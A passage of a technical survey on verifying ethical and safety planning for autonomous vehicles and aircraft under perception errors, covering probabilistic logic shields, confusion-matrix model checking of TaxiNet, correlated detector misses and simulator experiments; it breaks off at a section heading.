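A and B tie on risk to people, so the planner prefers B to A. B and C also tie, so it prefers C to B. But A and C differ by more than the tolerance, so it prefers A to C. Wongpiromsarn's risk-aware rulebooks avoid this circular preference by measuring every route against one fixed tolerated level, which somebody still has to choose. With a level of 0.001, A and B comply and C does not, so the planner chooses B.

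### What the score has to mean

Calculating an expected cost reliably requires accurate probabilities. A neural network is well calibrated when its confidence scores match how often it is right. For example, a person should be present in about 30 of every 100 cases where the network gives "person" a score of 0.3. Neural networks are often overconfident, but engineers can correct the scores by comparing them with the labels on images not used in training.

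The runway calculation needs p to be well calibrated at very low values, where calibration is hardest to check. The aircraft should turn right only if p is below 0.001. To be 95 percent confident that people are present in fewer than one in 1,000 of the cases below that threshold, engineers need about 3,000 independent cases with no people in them. Successive frames of one video are not independent. Engineers would also have to repeat the test for night, rain and people who are kneeling, since scores that are right on average can still be too low at night and too high by day.

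A detector divides its confidence among the classes it knows, so it may misclassify an object unlike anything in its training data. For example, it may give an employee carrying a large sheet of plywood a low score as a pedestrian. Autoware's detectors can label an object "unknown", but then the designers have to decide how much harm to expect from hitting it. Suppose the detector reports an unknown object on the right with probability 0.1. If the designers assume that one in 20 unknown objects on a runway is a person, the chance of hitting somebody by turning right is 0.005, and the aircraft should turn left. If they assume one in 200, the chance is 0.0005, and it should turn right. Engineers could estimate the proportion by recording what such objects turn out to be, but there are few examples on runways.

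### Probabilistic logic and shields

ProbLog is a programming language in which facts can have probabilities. The line "0.3 :: person(right)" means that a person is on the right with probability 0.3, and ordinary logical rules derive further statements from such facts. Each combination of true and false facts is called a possible world. To calculate a world's probability, ProbLog multiplies together the probability of each true fact and one minus the probability of each false fact. The probability of a conclusion is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in which it holds.

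DeepProbLog extends the ProbLog language so that neural networks supply the probabilities. NeurASP does the same for answer set programming, a style of logic programming in which one program can have several acceptable solutions. Both can train their networks through the logic. For example, DeepProbLog can train a network to read handwritten digits from pairs of images labeled only with the sum of the two digits.

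*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) uses ProbLog to build a shield, a component that keeps a learning program from taking unsafe actions. The paper criticizes earlier shields for classifying every action as either safe or unsafe, often on the assumption that the sensors are perfect. In its driving example, a network assigns probability 0.8 to an obstacle ahead, and a rule assigns probability 0.9 to a crash if the car accelerates toward an obstacle. Multiplying the two gives a 0.72 probability that accelerating causes a crash, so accelerating is safe with probability 0.28.

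The shield then adjusts the policy π, which gives the probability of choosing each action a in state s:

π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) × π(a | s) / P(safe | s)

Here P(safe | s) is the probability that an action chosen by the original policy is safe. Suppose that policy is equally likely to turn the aircraft on the runway left or right, and "safe" means hitting nobody. The left turn is safe with probability 1 and the right turn with probability 0.7, so P(safe | s) is 0.85. The shield lowers the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.7) / 0.85, or about 0.41.

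Yang and colleagues prove that a shielded policy is never less safe than the original, and in this example the chance of hitting nobody rises from 0.85 to 0.88. But the aircraft would still turn toward the employee 41 percent of the time. Training can reduce this figure because the method also penalizes unsafe policies. The designers choose a coefficient α that sets how much the penalty weighs against the reward for completing the task.

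ProbLog also assumes the probabilistic facts are independent unless a rule connects them. Suppose each of two cameras misses the employee in one case in ten. If their errors are independent, both miss in one case in 100. In fog, both may fail for the same reason, and both could miss in close to one case in ten. A programmer can add fog as a separate fact that affects both cameras, but can do this only for shared causes that somebody has thought of.

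A shield that checks only one step ahead can approve an action that becomes dangerous later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that accelerates toward a green light and cannot stop in time when the light turns red. The paper's shield estimates the safety of a whole maneuver, such as driving to the next intersection. For each way the maneuver could unfold, it multiplies the safety probabilities of the individual steps, and it learns the average of these products from experience.

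If each of a maneuver's 20 steps is safe with probability 0.99, multiplying these probabilities gives a 0.82 probability that the whole maneuver is safe. Multiplying assumes that the risks at different steps are independent. If the only doubt is whether one object on the route is a person, the same doubt recurs at every step, so the whole maneuver is safe with probability 0.99.

In a simulated town, a version of the shield that learned while driving cut safety violations by 87 percent on the larger map, compared with an unshielded program that chose among the same maneuvers. The result supports looking further ahead, but Ascari and colleagues assumed correct rules and gave the program noise-free sensor readings, so they did not test the shield against a detector's errors.

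### Likelihood levels and competing arguments

Giancola (2023), in *Reasoning with cognitive likelihood for artificially-intelligent agents*, points out that people in traffic do not calculate probabilities. A driver whose light has just turned green sees another car accelerate toward a red light, concludes that it will very likely run the light, and waits. No sensor detects the other driver's intention, so the waiting driver has to infer it from the acceleration.

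Giancola models such reasoning by extending the Rensselaer group's calculus with eleven levels of belief, from 5 (certain) through 0 (evenly balanced) to −5 (certainly not). Level 1 means more likely than not, 2 likely, 3 beyond reasonable doubt and 4 evident. An earlier model for such levels is OSCAR, a program by the philosopher John Pollock that gave each statement a strength between 0 and 1. Pollock refused to treat these strengths as probabilities.

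*Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* (Bringsjord, Giancola and colleagues, 2024) gives some of the rules for assigning levels to beliefs. A perception produces a belief at level 4, since the perception might be an illusion. A statement by another agent produces a belief at level 1. A conclusion drawn from several beliefs gets the lowest level among them. A program called ShadowAdjudicator searches for arguments on each side of a question. An argument with a higher level can defeat one with a lower level, and new evidence can reverse the result.

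These rules allow for mistaken perception, but the new calculus also keeps the older rules that make perception infallible. An engineer who connects a real detector would still have to work around those older rules.

Giving every detection the same fixed level also discards its score, so detections at 0.51 and 0.99 both become "evident". To keep the difference, designers need a table that converts scores into levels. A score of 0.3 might become −1 (more unlikely than not), and the aircraft would then believe at level 1 that the right side is clear. It would turn left only if another rule required level 3 before it drove into a space where a person could be. "Beyond reasonable doubt" is closer to ordinary moral language than 0.001, but designers still have to decide which scores qualify as beyond reasonable doubt.

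Taking the lowest level gives the conclusion the highest confidence that the premises allow, because the chance that several statements are all true cannot exceed the lowest of their probabilities and is often much smaller. For the child at the crosswalk, the lowest probability was 0.6, but the chance that all three statements were true was about 0.38 if the errors are independent. Using the lowest value is cautious when the conclusion is that the car must give way, but dangerous when the conclusion is that the road is clear.

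Levels are most useful when sources disagree. *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) considers a program that has to make an ethical decision after one sensing agent reports a statement, another reports its negation, and a third rejects both. On the runway, a controller might radio that an employee is on the right while the camera detects nobody. If an engineer enters the camera's result as a perception that nobody is there, its level 4 defeats the controller's level 1, and the aircraft turns right. If the engineer treats the result as no information, the controller's warning stands.

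Missing evidence can also leave the program without any argument. When fog hid three clues of a puzzle from the group's robot PERI.2, its automated reasoner could not find a solution. An aircraft rolling without brakes has to turn one way or the other even if its program has no argument for either direction.

### Inferring hidden objects

Abduction is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. Given background rules T and an observation O, a program searches for a hypothesis H that is consistent with T and, together with T, implies O. If several hypotheses qualify, it usually chooses the simplest or the one with the lowest cost.

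This can help when the tracker loses a child behind a parked van. The child may still be there, may have walked away on the far side, or may never have existed because the first detection was false. If the program assumes the child is still there, it can keep the name child1 for a person it cannot see. Kimbrell and colleagues' rule, which infers that a light is red from a vehicle stopped in front of it, also goes from an effect to a likely cause. The rule fails if the vehicle has broken down.

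A preference for simple explanations can conflict with caution. A false detection explains the child's disappearance without any hidden person, so a program that minimizes hidden objects may choose that explanation. Designers can make the program favor the hidden-child explanation, but they then have to decide how strongly. The planner also needs a location to brake for, but the hypothesis that the child is somewhere behind the van gives no measured position or speed.

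Abduction also needs an observation to explain. If the employee on the runway leaves no trace in the sensor data, the program has no basis for proposing that a person is there. A maintenance truck with an open door could supply that basis if somebody has written a rule connecting open doors with workers nearby.

### Test propositions

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, divide the work between ethics and data differently. They assess action plans, rules of the form "if these reasons apply, do this". An ethical principle yields a test proposition for each plan, and the plan is ethical only if the proposition is true. Observation, with help from surveys or machine learning, determines whether the proposition is true.

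One of their principles is that an agent must be able to act on its reasons even if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. For a plan with reasons C and action A, the test proposition is:

◇ₐ P(∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

Here ◇ₐ means that agent a can rationally believe what follows, and P means that what follows is physically possible. The arrow ⇒ₓ means that x regards the reasons as justifying the action. Suppose an ambulance plans to use its siren whenever that shortens the trip, even without an emergency. The proposition is true only if sirens would still shorten trips when every ambulance used them this way. If research shows that most drivers would then ignore sirens, the proposition is false and the plan is unethical.

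This avoids part of the perception problem. For an automated ambulance, the agent is the software's designer, who can spend months studying how drivers respond to sirens before the vehicle is on the road. But the reasons in a plan can still depend on perception. In one plan, the reason is that a pedestrian is dashing in front of the car, and only the car's sensors can establish that, within a fraction of a second.

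In that example, another driver is following closely. The relevant principle forbids plans that an agent must believe to be incompatible with other people's ethical plans. Braking is permitted because the designer can rationally believe that the driver behind may avoid a collision, "even if this is improbable". Failing to brake violates the principle, since the designer cannot believe that the pedestrian would still be able to carry out their plans. The car does not need information about the pedestrian's intentions, because serious injury would prevent the pedestrian from carrying out almost any of them.

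This test gives little protection in the runway example. With p = 0.3, quite possibly nobody is on the right, so the designer can believe that the right turn will leave everyone's plans intact. The turn passes, and it might still pass at p = 0.9 unless somebody sets the probability at which such a belief stops being rational. Kim and colleagues also require an action to produce at least as much expected utility as any alternative that passes the other tests. With the penalties in the runway example, this would send the aircraft left, but the choice would then depend on those penalties again.

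### Several moral theories and uncertain outcomes

In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, including Louise Dennis, try to handle uncertainty without relying on expected cost alone. They object that if an injury is assigned a cost of 10 and a death 100, ten injuries count the same as a death. They also describe an absolute rule, which treats any nonzero probability of a violation as a violation. A detector's score is almost never exactly zero, so an absolute rule against risking a person's life would forbid nearly every route.

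The method builds on hypothetical retrospection, a procedure proposed by the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson. A decision-maker imagines looking back from each possible outcome and asks whether the choice was justified given what was known at the time. For example, suppose a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug that has a 50 percent chance of saving lives. If it chooses the drug and fails, it has no reason for regret because it knowingly accepted that risk, whereas choosing the beauty product would give it reason to regret missing a chance to save lives.

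An earlier version, *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023), applied the procedure to single decisions, and the 2025 version extends it to sequences of actions. The program creates an argument for each policy from each of its possible outcomes. One argument attacks another policy's argument if, according to some moral theory, the attacking argument's outcome was better and its policy had better prospects at the time of the decision. For each policy, the program multiplies the probability of each outcome by the number of attacks on the corresponding argument and adds up the results. It chooses the policy with the lowest sum, which is called the policy's non-acceptability.

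If the runway costs are the only theory and p = 0.3, the left turn has the better prospects. The left turn attacks the outcome in which the right turn hits the employee, so the right turn scores 0.3 and the left turn scores 0. The table also includes a smaller probability and an absolute rule against risking a person, and it assumes that the left side is certainly empty.

| p | Theories | Left | Right | Choice |
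|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | cost only | 0 | 0.3 | left |
| 0.0005 | cost only | 1 | 0 | right |
| 0.0005 | cost and absolute rule, equal rank | 1 | 0.0005 | right |
| 0.0005 | absolute rule ranked above cost | 0 | 0.0005 | left |

If the ranks are equal, the absolute rule barely counts, because the procedure multiplies any objection based on it by a tiny probability. Ranking the rule highest brings back the strict ranking and its sensitivity to tiny differences. Kolker and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of ranks to the people who approve the system.

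They tested the planner on a dilemma in which Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin and can steal some from his neighbor Carla, who may need it herself. When Hal's and Carla's interests had equal rank, the planner chose a policy that put Carla at some risk, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. When Carla's interests came first, it chose a policy with no expected harm to her. Adding an absolute rule against theft at equal rank raised the non-acceptability to 0.237 but did not change the expected outcome for either person. The runs took 52 to 77 milliseconds on a laptop, which would fit within the 0.2 seconds that the car near the crosswalk had to spare, but a street has far more possible states than this dilemma.

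The probabilities in the insulin case are given in the problem description. The model also assumes that the current state is known and only the outcomes of actions are uncertain. In the runway case, the uncertainty is about the current state, because the employee may or may not be there. Treating the employee's presence as a chance outcome of turning right works for a single decision, but not for a vehicle that could slow down and take another image, because the new image would change p.

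For systems that also have ordinary goals, Kolker and colleagues add a budget, which limits how much an agent may give up for moral reasons before reaching its goal. Without one, an automated investment manager might donate to charity until its owner went bankrupt. A car's budget might limit how many minutes it may lose waiting behind cyclists, but the moral theories in the planner don't determine that number.

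Upreti, Ciupa and Belle (2025), in *Towards Developing Ethical Reasoners*, put the uncertainty about facts and the weight of ethical priorities into one sum. For each combination of a circumstance c and an ethical priority e, they multiply three numbers and then add the products:

U(a) = Σ P(c) × P(e | c) × u(a | c, e)

P(c) is the probability of the circumstance, P(e | c) is the probability of giving priority e precedence in that circumstance, and u is the utility of action a. P(c) can be calibrated against observations, since a person either was or was not on the runway. No observation can show that P(e | c) is wrong, because it expresses how much the designers care. Once the two are multiplied, they can't be distinguished in the total, so a poor camera can have the same effect as a low regard for people. For example, a person with a probability of 0.3 and a weight of 1 contributes as much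 as a person with a probability of 0.6 and a weight of 0.5.

*NAEL* (Lerma and Peñaloza, 2025) separates ignorance from disbelief by giving each statement three values, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. The statement "a person is on the right" might have the values 0.3, 0.7 and 0 in clear weather, but 0.05, 0.15 and 0.8 in dense fog. A single probability cannot express that difference. However, in the paper's example of a program that distributes water during a drought, a community with very uncertain data may receive a lower ethical priority. If an aircraft followed the same policy, fog would lower the person's priority, even though fog is a reason to take more care.

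### Language models as translators

Vision-language models are large neural networks trained on images and text. They can describe things that a detector has no class for, such as a police officer directing traffic, so they could supply some of the concepts that ethical rules need. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception*, gave such a model camera images with the instruction "Build a scene graph from this image." It returned triplets of a subject, a relation and an object, such as a van in front of a truck. A programmer can write each triplet directly as a predicate, such as InFrontOf(van, truck).

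Hallyburton and Pajic aimed to detect attacks on sensors. An attacker can shift a vehicle in the lidar data by more than 40 meters while its outline still matches the camera image almost perfectly, so ordinary checks between the sensors find no conflict. They used geometric rules to derive a second set of relations from the lidar boxes and compared it with the model's description. In a simulated scene with a car, a van, a bicycle and a truck, the comparison exposed a shifted van because the two sources disagreed about its relation to the truck. The same comparison could check the facts given to an ethical planner. One scene is not enough to estimate how often the model describes a relation that does not exist, and ordinary sensor noise may also cause a mismatch.

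A triplet also includes no probability. When a model describes the runway as clear, it has in effect applied a threshold that no engineer chose. Designers could have the model output a confidence score, but they would have to calibrate it as they would a detector's. Speed is also a constraint, so Hallyburton and Pajic propose using the large models offline and smaller, specialized networks in the moving vehicle.

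Language models could also translate traffic rules into logic before the vehicle drives. For example, the rule "Do not pass a cyclist unless you can leave 1.5 meters" could become ¬Clear(c) → F Pass(car, c), which forbids passing cyclist c when there is too little room. It could also become Clear(c) → P Pass(car, c), which permits passing when there is enough. The two formulas look similar, but the second forbids nothing. A planner that permits every action it cannot prove forbidden, as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's does in its first test, could then pass a cyclist at any distance. A model checker would not find the mistake, because it would check the planner against the wrong formula. A person who can read deontic logic would have time to find it before the vehicle leaves the factory, whereas nobody has time to check a scene description while the car is moving.

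## Verification with measured perception errors

Dennis and Fisher's group checks an agent's decisions with a model checker that covers both true and false beliefs but does not account for how likely each false belief is. Engineers can measure that likelihood by testing a network on labeled images. Several research groups have used such measurements to calculate the probability that a vehicle with an imperfect network ends up somewhere dangerous.

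### An aircraft on a taxiway

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing network that helps keep an aircraft on the center line of a taxiway. It uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle between its heading and the line. A controller uses these estimates to steer.

The camera and the network are too complex to describe exactly in a proof. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), by Păsăreanu and colleagues, replaces both with a record of how often the network was right. The researchers sorted positions and headings into a few categories, ran the network on 11,108 labeled images and counted the results. The table for headings, known as a confusion matrix, looks like this:

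| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 (67.5%) | 2,139 (30.4%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Left | 91 (4.3%) | 2,010 (95.7%) | 0 |
| Right | 744 (37.7%) | 211 (10.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

The percentages become probabilities in a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state. Here a state is the aircraft's true position and heading. If the aircraft is pointing right, the model gives the controller the reading "left" with probability 0.107, and a controller that corrects for a left heading then turns the aircraft further right. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is:

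P(s, s′) = Σ α(s, y), over all readings y that make the controller steer the aircraft from s to s′

Here α(s, y) is the probability of reading y in state s, taken from the confusion matrix.

The probabilistic model checker PRISM then adds up the probabilities of all paths that leave the taxiway within a given number of steps. As a simplified example, suppose an aircraft on the line drifts to the edge with probability 0.1 per step, and an aircraft at the edge leaves the taxiway with probability 0.2 and otherwise returns to the line. An aircraft that starts on the line then leaves the taxiway within two steps with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, and within three steps with probability 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.038.

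For the real model, PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds to cover 30 steps. Păsăreanu and colleagues graphed the resulting probabilities and reported that their industrial partner cared more about trends than exact values. They also calculated confidence intervals to account for the limited number of images, but could not extend this calculation beyond four steps within two hours.

*Closed-loop Analysis* then adds a run-time check that detects patterns in the network's internal values that tend to accompany large errors. If an image triggers such a pattern, the system discards the reading and takes another image. After a set number of failures in a row, it hands control to a fail-safe such as the pilot. The check accepted 82.1 percent of the images, and accuracy on those rose from 62.39 to 65.78 percent for position and from 69.99 to 76 percent for heading. The calculated chance of leaving the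 taxiway fell, although about a quarter of the accepted heading readings were still wrong.

In the model, each new image has an independent 17.9 percent chance of failing the check, so the probability of three failures in a row is 0.179³, or about 0.6 percent. But glare that spoils one image will probably spoil the next, so the true figure could be much closer to 17.9 percent.

### Separate models for light and dark

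TaxiNet's errors depend heavily on lighting. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided the images into bright and dark ones. The network's heading estimate was correct for 91.25 percent of the bright images and 53.87 percent of the dark ones. The researchers built a separate Markov chain for each condition and joined the chains in sequences of two stretches, each 20 steps long. The table gives the highest probability that the aircraft strays too far from the center line, provided that it has at least a 0.9 probability of starting on the line and pointing straight.

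| Lighting | Probability of error over 40 steps |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| Lighting drawn at random at every step | 0.307 |

The last row uses the earlier method of pooling all the images, which overstates the danger in daylight by a factor of ten and understates it in the dark by almost half.

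Watson and colleagues also derived a rule for conditions that change in an unknown order. If the chance of an error in each stretch is at most ε under every condition, the chance of at least one error over k stretches is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k. The rule requires each stretch to end in a range of states from which the bound ε still applies. With ε = 0.05 and ten stretches, the bound is about 40 percent.

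The method works for a network of any size because it needs only the network's outputs on test images. But an expert must list the relevant conditions in advance and collect labeled images for each. For example, the bright and dark models do not cover snow on the taxiway.

*Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (2026) estimates probabilities from sampled runs instead of calculating them from a complete model. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses past errors to compute a bound that new errors will stay within at a chosen rate, as long as the new data resembles the old.

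Păsăreanu and colleagues call their analysis average-case. A worst-case analysis instead determines which readings the network must never give if the vehicle is to stay safe. Watson and colleagues point out that these requirements guarantee safety when the network meets them, but give no probability of safety when it does not.

### Ten misses in a row

A detector that misses a pedestrian in a single frame rarely causes harm, because the tracker can fill the gap. Ten misses in a row are more serious. At ten frames a second, a car traveling at 50 kilometers an hour covers 14 meters during those misses. If they began when the pedestrian first came into view, the tracker has no track to extend.

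Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 5 percent of frames. If the errors are independent, the probability of missing the pedestrian in ten given frames in a row is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. If the errors are fully correlated, so that the detector misses the pedestrian in either all ten frames or none, the probability is 5 percent. Between these extremes, the probability depends on how likely one miss is to follow another.

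| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Chance of ten misses in a row |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | about 1 in 10 trillion |
| 50% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 90% | about 1 in 50 |
| 100% (fully correlated) | 1 in 20 |

The overall miss rate is 5 percent in every row, so a test that scores frames individually cannot distinguish between them.

Real perception errors are partly correlated. *Failing to Learn* (2017) reports that detectors often detect an object in one frame and lose it in the next, even with little motion. A tracker can easily bridge such misses, but poor lighting affects many frames at once. Suppose half of the trips using TaxiNet are in the dark, and its heading errors are independent once the lighting is known. Based on Watson and colleagues' accuracy figures, the chance of ten wrong readings in a row is then about 1 in 4,600. Averaging the error rates for light and dark and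 assuming independence would give about 1 in 410,000.

Long gaps in detection also appear to matter more than the overall detection rate. In simulations of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that raising the detection rate above about 75 percent prevented no further collisions, while the duration of the gaps had a much larger effect. *The missing link* (2021) proposes a formula linking the error rate for single frames to the rate of dangerous sequences. The formula has to change with conditions such as rain, because repeated errors in locating an oncoming car can produce a wrong speed estimate and a dangerous left turn.

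Many perception errors have little effect on driving. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, 2026) score a missed object by how hard the car would have to brake or steer to avoid it, and a phantom object by how much speed the car would lose. In two collections of recorded driving, 65 to 93 percent of errors fell below the thresholds they chose. They recommend the scores for finding failures worth studying, not as a substitute for safety tests of the complete vehicle.

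### Rare failures and unfamiliar surroundings

Testing can establish a low failure rate without assuming that frames are independent, but it takes many trials. If a failure has probability p per trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below p, engineers need this chance to be at most 0.05, which takes about 3/p trials without a failure. For a rate of one in 10 million, that is about 30 million trials. For one failure in a billion hours, a level used in aviation safety targets, it is about 3 billion hours, or 34 years of nonstop operation for a fleet of 10,000 vehicles. Any failure in that time lengthens the test, and retraining the network may require restarting it.

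Assuming that misses are independent from frame to frame makes a much smaller test look sufficient. A few hundred frames are enough to estimate a 5 percent miss rate, and multiplying that rate across ten frames gives a one in 10 trillion chance of missing all ten. That result is unreliable because a test of that size could not reveal that long runs of misses are far more common than the assumption implies.

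A model can also omit rare errors. In the table for TaxiNet, the network never classified a left heading as right in 2,101 images, and Păsăreanu and colleagues ignored such unobserved transitions when they calculated their confidence intervals. Even if the images were independent, a true error rate as high as about 1 in 700 would be consistent with that result.

The figures also apply only to surroundings like those in the test images. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) write in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* that none of the earlier methods they reviewed gives a guarantee once the images change. Their method replaces each probability in the model with an interval wide enough to allow for the limited data. The model checker then assumes the worst values within the intervals and calculates a bound β on the chance of an unsafe trip.

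Before using the vehicle somewhere new, engineers collect labeled data there and estimate the probability 1 − γ that the new error rates fall within the old intervals. They can then say, with confidence 1 − γ, that a trip is safe with probability at least 1 − β. If the new surroundings are very different, this confidence falls, and engineers can tell that the proof may no longer apply.

Peper and colleagues prefer to use the median confidence across all states as the single figure for the whole vehicle, because states with little data would otherwise lower the figure. But the median can be high even if the network performs badly in almost half the states, and an accident can start from any of them. Peper and colleagues tested the method on an artificial route-following task and on "mountain car", a standard exercise in which a simulated car must build up enough momentum to climb a hill.

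### Keeping the network in the model

*Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) puts the trained network itself into the model, which is a neurosymbolic version of the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), where the true state is hidden. The environment has continuous quantities such as positions, and the network sorts each situation into one of a finite number of labels. A symbolic program stores the label and chooses its next action based on what it has stored.

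For common types of network, the situations that receive the same label form polyhedra, regions with flat boundaries. A computer can find these regions exactly or approximately, so the planner can calculate where the network is wrong instead of how often. If a network labels obstacles up to 12 meters away as "near" when the designers intended 10, a planner with the exact boundary can allow for the difference. After each label, the planner also rules out every situation the network would have labeled differently.

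Yan and colleagues' prototype handled two case studies, a car looking for a parking space and an aircraft avoiding a collision. It gave tighter guarantees than a standard solver but took more computation, mainly because of its operations on polyhedra. *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (2023), which extends the approach to situations with an opponent, reports the same difficulty. The perception function also takes the state of the environment as its input, so to model a camera, designers would have to describe how every situation produces an image, a step the confusion matrix avoids.

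Yan and colleagues assume that the network always gives the same label in the same situation, so a car waiting where the network misreads the scene would get the wrong label every time. The TaxiNet model instead draws a new reading at each step. Readings from a real camera fall somewhere between these two cases, because small changes in light and angle alter some readings but not others.

### Requirements for perception itself

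Some researchers write formal requirements for the detector's output over time. Timed quality temporal logic can refer to an object's number, its class, the detector's confidence and the time between two frames. To do this, it stores the time of a frame in a variable so that later parts of a formula can refer back to it. *PerceMon* (2021) monitors such requirements while a system runs, using an extension that also covers the position and overlap of the boxes around objects. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) gives this example in a related logic:

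∃id@x. (C(id) = car ∧ ◇(τ − x ≤ 1.5 ∧ P(id) > 0.9))

In words, the detector lists some object as a car at time x, and within 1.5 seconds its confidence in that object exceeds 0.9. An engineer could also require that any pedestrian on the list remain on it for at least a second, which would reveal objects that flicker in and out. Checking arbitrary formulas in this logic can take too long to be practical, so a monitor in a moving vehicle needs a simpler subset of it.

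Such a formula applies only to objects on the list. If the detector never reports the employee on the runway, no object number refers to that person, so a monitor that reads only the list finds no violation. During development, engineers can compare the list with human labels, but a vehicle in service has no labels.

### An ethical planner in the same model

None of these case studies includes an ethical planner. TaxiNet's controller follows a line, and Yan and colleagues' planner maximizes a numerical reward. Peper and colleagues come closest with an example requirement that a car stop within five seconds whenever it observes a pedestrian in the road, but they did not test it.

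The confusion-matrix method could accommodate the Ethan agent. The method treats the controller as a fixed rule that turns readings into actions, and the agent's choice of a route is such a rule once the available plans and their labels are fixed. Suppose the employee is on the right side of the runway, and tests show that the detector misses people there 5 percent of the time. If the agent decides from a single reading, the model checker would calculate a 0.05 probability that it turns toward the employee. This result would combine the proof that the agent chooses the least unethical plan it believes it has with a measurement of how often its beliefs are wrong.

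The main difficulty would be collecting enough data. The matrix needs a row for every combination of facts that the rules mention, and ten true-or-false predicates have 1,024 combinations. At 3,000 images per combination, engineers would need about three million labeled images, including many of people on runways in front of moving aircraft. Measuring errors for each predicate separately would require only ten small tables, but it would treat the errors as independent, much as Păsăreanu and colleagues did for position and heading. Fog that hides the employee may also hide the crossing aircraft, and engineers using separate tables would then greatly underestimate how often the system misses both.

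## Experiments in simulators and on recorded driving

A model checker can calculate how a planner would behave at a given rate of perception errors, while experiments can show what happens when rules and perception software run together. Researchers run these experiments on recordings of real traffic or in a simulator, which computes how a virtual world responds to a virtual car. In experiments where a neural network supplies the facts, the rules almost always concern traffic or common sense. The experiments with ethical principles take their facts from the simulator, which always has everyone's correct position.

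### Following a car behind a bus

*Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving* (Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan, 2020) uses abduction to help a tracker keep the same ID number for an object that passes behind another. For each frame, a neural detector supplies boxes, and a motion filter predicts where each known object should be. Clingo, a solver for answer set programming, then matches boxes to objects. If an object has no box, Clingo must also choose an event that explains why, such as the object leaving the field of view, the object moving behind something, or the detector missing it.

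In one recording, a car drives behind a bus in frame 235. The car's predicted box overlaps the bus and matches no detection, so the program infers that the bus is hiding the car. When the car emerges in frame 268, the program gives it the same number as before.

Suchan and colleagues compared the program with a baseline tracker on KITTI, a collection of street recordings with human labels. They used the labels only to score the results.

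| Result on KITTI | Cars, baseline | Cars, abduction | Pedestrians, baseline | Pedestrians, abduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed objects | 11,182 | 10,439 | 6,119 | 5,477 |
| False detections | 785 | 1,311 | 1,261 | 1,899 |
| Identity switches | 1,097 | 165 | 539 | 115 |
| Tracking accuracy | 45.7% | 50.5% | 28.7% | 32.6% |

For pedestrians, abduction removed 642 misses but added 638 false detections, so almost all the gain in accuracy came from fewer identity switches. A planner could therefore keep the name child1 attached to the same child more reliably. Judging by these figures, though, the system still missed about half of the roughly 11,100 labeled pedestrian boxes. On crowded scenes filmed from slightly above, where people rarely hide each other completely, accuracy rose by only 1.2 percentage points.

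The program can also predict where a hidden car will reappear, and Suchan and colleagues wrote a rule that warns when one is about to emerge ahead. They suggest that an autonomous car could slow down in response, but they did not connect the warning to a vehicle's controls.

### Correcting a misread traffic light

Kimbrell and colleagues tested their logic program, which infers the color of a traffic light from the behavior of nearby vehicles, in the driving simulator CARLA. They recorded traffic in four simulated towns with 100 or 200 other vehicles, some of it in bad weather. Neural networks interpreted the camera images, and the simulator supplied the correct answers for scoring. When the logic program and the network gave different colors for a light, the system used the program's answer.

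The combined system was more accurate than the network alone in all eight recordings, by 5 to 56 percentage points. The largest gain was in Town 3 with 200 vehicles, where accuracy rose from 26 to 81 percent. However, the published precision and recall imply that the light was red in about 81 percent of those frames, so a program that always answered "red" would have scored almost as well. In Town 4 with 100 vehicles, the combined system still missed about four out of five red lights.

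One accuracy figure differs between two publications on this work. For Town 1 with 100 vehicles, *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Kimbrell, 2025) reports 95 percent accuracy for the combined system, while the 2026 paper reports 85 percent. The lower figure is probably a misprint, because both publications report essentially the same precision and recall, which imply 95 percent.

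In another test, a stopped vehicle blocked a lane, and the program inferred an obstacle from other cars changing lanes. The combined system scored 100 percent. But every frame contained an obstacle and every recording contained a group of cars changing lanes, so the test could not reveal false alarms.

In a harder test, the road contained animals that the network had never seen in training. The network alone detected none of them. For this test, Kimbrell and colleagues activated the logic program only when the network's uncertainty was high. The combined system found the animal in 29 percent of the relevant frames in one town and 33 percent in another, without any false alarms. The corrected output did not steer a car in any of these tests, so they do not show whether the corrections would prevent collisions.

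### A solver that guides a driving network

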